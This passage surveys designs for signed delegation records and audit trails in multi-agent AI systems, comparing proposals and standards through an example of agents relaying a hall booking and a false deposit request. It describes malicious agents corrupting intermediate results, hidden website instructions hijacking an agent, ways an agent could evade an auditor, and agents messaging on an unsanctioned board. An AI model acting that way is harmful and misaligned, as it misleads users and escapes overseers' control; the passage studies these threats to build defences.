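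Liu and Yu tested their software on 27,000 altered chains, such as ones with a middle step removed, and it rejected them all. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't cover attacks the researchers hadn't thought of. For chains five levels deep, checking the ancestry took an average of 0.02 milliseconds for the signed list, 0.07 for the Merkle chain and 0.5 for the co-signed graph.

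They also tried the designs in a small working system, with all the agents running on one laptop. A parent agent found a child through its A2A Agent Card, and the child looked up some evidence and wrote a text with a language model. All 30 tasks with co-signing passed the checks, and a deliberate attempt to use only the child's key failed. These tasks averaged 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any records. The signed list averaged 826 even though it requires less work than co-signing, so some of the difference is probably noise. In a separate test on three Amazon servers in different zones, creating a record took about 4 milliseconds and checking a chain about 5, not counting encrypted connections or secure key storage.

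### Linking every message in a task

Both designs focus on who delegated to whom. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) also record what each agent did and what it asked the next one to do. Their paper, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, studies systems in which each agent completes part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice, with nobody overseeing the whole process.

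One dishonest agent can make many of such a system's answers wrong. In tests with teams of four agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a malicious agent passed on a false intermediate result. Among tasks that reached that agent, this spoiled 46% of the answers the team would otherwise have got right. With Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, the figure was 86%.

As a defence, agents could vouch for one another's keys, as in the PGP web of trust, and sign every message, but Laws and colleagues find this insufficient. The signatures would expose impostors and altered messages, but they wouldn't show which message led to which. If the research agent signs "provisionally available" and Hall Finder signs "free on Saturday", both signatures are valid even if Hall Finder ignored the research agent's report. Hall Finder could also claim it was answering a different request.

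Their Verified Execution Trace connects the messages. The message at step i contains

m_i = (task number, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work remaining, allowed agents, H(m_(i−1)))

where H(m_(i−1)) is the hash of the previous message. The sender signs H(m_i).

Ruth signs message 0, which contains her request, a deadline and a list of agents that may take part. Her assistant signs message 1 to the research agent. The research agent signs message 2 to Hall Finder. Message 2 lists "provisionally available" as the work done and publication as the work remaining. Hall Finder signs message 3, which returns the result to Ruth. Since message 3 contains the hash of message 2, Hall Finder can't later claim that the research agent said the hall was definitely free.

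Before accepting a task, each agent checks that:

1. the signatures are valid
2. the sender and receiver are the right agents and are on Ruth's list
3. nobody has changed her list or deadline
4. the steps are in order and on time
5. it hasn't already accepted this step

An agent can check either the latest signature alone or the whole trace. Laws and colleagues recommend checking the whole trace, because the cryptography takes milliseconds, while a typical task on GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 45 seconds.

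They prove that nobody can alter an honest agent's message, or put a different message before it, without breaking the signature scheme or the hash function. If an agent signs two different messages for the same step, anyone who finds both can prove that the agent cheated. But Hall Finder could return an accurate result to Ruth and post a false one for Nadia. The auditor would miss the false result, because they would ask the agents on Ruth's list for their copies, and Nadia's assistant isn't on that list.

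#### Finding the dishonest agent

After checking the signatures, the auditor gives the trace to a language model and asks which agent was malicious. Across 13 kinds of attack, the auditor identified the right agent in 98% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four agents. For four kinds of attack, checks during the task caught the attack but could only narrow the blame to two agents, one of them innocent. The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, identifying the right agent 83% of the time.

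The researchers told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and to name one even if none seemed guilty. This is reasonable if an audit happens only after something has gone wrong, but the tests don't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent when there was no attack. The results also depended on the prompt. On seven kinds of attack, a prompt adapted from earlier work averaged 64%, while the researchers' own prompt averaged 96%.

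An auditor could catch Hall Finder dropping "provisionally", because the trace contains both versions. The auditor couldn't tell that the library's website was out of date, because every message in the trace would be consistent with the mistake. The method also assumes that malicious agents don't work together, but a single operator could violate that assumption by running two agents in the chain.

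### Authority and evidence take different routes

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two networks that are easy to confuse. One shows who gave authority to whom, and the other where information came from and went. In the example, authority passes from Ruth to her assistant, the research agent and Hall Finder. Information passes from the library's website to the research agent, Hall Finder and Nadia's assistant.

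The library is missing from the first route because nobody delegated anything to it. A delegation record can therefore be complete and still leave out the evidence root. If three neighbours' assistants all relied on the same page of the library's website, Nadia would see three separate delegation chains but have only one piece of evidence.

Nadia is missing from the first route too. A perfect record back to Ruth would show that Ruth had asked for information about a hall, but it wouldn't give Hall Finder permission to collect a deposit. Only Nadia, not Ruth, can authorise Nadia's assistant to spend Nadia's money, and the request for payment should come from the library.

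Hidden instructions cause trouble because they cross from one network to the other. A website has no authority over the research agent, but an agent that obeys the site's text acts with Ruth's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each tool use checked beforehand for both the agent's permission and the source of the content that prompted the action. A signature can't show that the agent was misled, because the agent did send the message.

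### Standards at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on agent identity but has no finished standard for it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OAuth and other existing standards instead of new protocols. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on identifying running software had adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version. HDP is at an earlier stage, since no working group had adopted Dalugoda's draft when the HDP paper appeared in March.

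Another new IETF group will work on how software can find an agent, learn what it offers and reach it. The IETF had approved the group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), by October. This work could help Nadia's assistant find Hall Finder, but not decide whether to believe the post.

There is less agreement on how agents should communicate. Before a July meeting, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* listed a proposed group on the subject as not yet chartered. Hayes (2026) reports in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that attendees supported forming the group but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Hayes describes the group as chartered, but according to minutes from the IETF (2026), the meeting was held to decide whether to charter one.

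The US government started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper with five areas to work on. In April, a review by Otsuka and colleagues found that the concept paper gave no guidance on how to implement them. It also found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from its creation through all its delegations.

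### What an overseer would need

Suppose a company is responsible for thousands of agents that exchange messages like these, and one of them sends out a false request for money. To find out what happened and limit the damage, the company would need eight guarantees:

1. Authentic origin: each message really comes from the person or agent named as its sender.
2. Bound content: nobody can attach a genuine record to a different message.
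3. Complete ancestry: no one can remove a step without detection.
4. Narrowing scope: an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add to them.
5. Marked authorship: each step shows whether a person or an AI wrote the text.
6. Evidence roots: the record identifies the original observations behind each claim.
7. Withdrawal: a correction reaches every message that depends on the mistake.
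8. Full coverage: agents can't communicate outside the recorded channels.

The table shows what each proposal provides, using the co-signed graph as the strongest of Liu and Yu's designs.

| Guarantee | HDP token | Co-signed graph | Verified Execution Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | For the issuer, not each agent | For each deployer | For the user and each agent |
| Bound content | No | Yes | Yes |
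| Complete ancestry | In part, since the last entries can disappear | Yes, between deployers | Yes, once the result reaches the user |
| Narrowing scope | Records one fixed scope | No | Enforces a fixed list of agents and a deadline |
| Marked authorship | Names the principal and agents, but not who wrote the text | No | Separates user from agents, but not who wrote the text |
| Evidence roots | No | No | No |
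| Withdrawal | No | No | No |
| Full coverage | No | No | No |

None of the proposals fully provides narrowing scope. Otsuka and colleagues say each delegation should keep or reduce an agent's permissions, never widen them. If S_i is the set of actions allowed at step i, the final agent should be able to do only

S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_n,

which means the actions that every step allowed. Ruth permitted searching and publishing, so no later agent could gain permission to request money. A record of the permissions isn't enough to stop an agent from ignoring them.

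*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes software that checks each action before an agent takes it and combines permissions when one agent delegates to another. In a simulated purchasing task, the software allowed no violations of strict rules when it could evaluate them exactly. But Besanson notes that a badly written rule would still let harmful actions through. A rule such as "Don't ask for money" is easy to enforce on a payment system but much harder on free text.

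The codes that C2PA uses for AI-generated pictures could be adapted to mark authorship at each step of a delegation, but the marks would depend on what each signer chooses to declare. Ruth's signature on a text doesn't show whether she wrote it or pasted it from a chatbot.

The research agent could help identify evidence roots by recording a hash of the web page it read and the time it read it. Matching hashes would show that two reports share a source, but different hashes wouldn't rule this out, because websites copy one another.

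Withdrawing a report is difficult because each record refers only to earlier ones. Hall Finder's record identifies the research agent's, but the research agent's record can't list reports that don't exist yet. Someone has to keep an index of later messages so that a correction can reach them, and Boots found that agents repaired more faulty reports when the correction listed those reports. Co-signing would help because a parent has to approve each child's record and could add it to a list. The list would end at Hall Finder, though, because nobody signs anything when Nadia's assistant reads a public post.

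Cancelling a key is a poor substitute. In Liu and Yu's design, a reader can stop accepting a deployer's key, but this also rejects the deployer's accurate reports, just as Nikon affected genuine photographs when it revoked its certificates. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens. Its tokens expire after 24 hours by default, and Nadia may have paid by then.

Signatures can't provide full coverage, because they don't help an overseer detect messages that nobody recorded. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. An overseer therefore needs to control which connections agents can make, as well as check the messages it receives. It could force all connections through a gateway that rejects unsigned messages, but this is practical only for agents on its own systems.

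### Privacy, control and delay

Delay is the smallest drawback, because signing and checking take milliseconds while language models usually take seconds. Co-signing can cause longer delays because the parent has to be online when the child finishes. If the company behind Ruth's assistant has an outage, the research agent can't complete its record and the delegation fails.

Privacy is a bigger problem. The Verified Execution Trace gives each agent the full text of every earlier step, so Hall Finder would see whatever Ruth had told her assistant about the party. HDP lets the issuer replace Ruth's name with a meaningless identifier, but her request remains readable. Removing the identifier invalidates the first signature. Liu and Yu's records contain a hash of the output instead of the text, which protects a long report but does little to protect a short one, because someone could hash a few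 likely messages, such as "The hall is free", and look for a match.

These systems also give somebody power over who can take part. Liu and Yu's system requires an organisation to approve deployers, and the one by Laws and colleagues requires reliable links between keys and identities as well as a trusted auditor. The approver could exclude a competitor or charge small operators more than they can afford. HDP avoids a central registry, but each reader still has to decide which issuers to trust. A company can reasonably accept central control over its own agents, but a public forum has more reason to worry about it, even though it also needs more protection from sybils.

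A full delegation record would be excessive for most posts about local halls. One signature from the library could be more useful to Nadia. If the library signed an offer stating the hall, date, deposit, payment account and expiry time, her assistant could check it no matter how many agents had passed it on. The signature would show who was asking for the money. It would also be good evidence that the hall was free, since the library controls its calendar.
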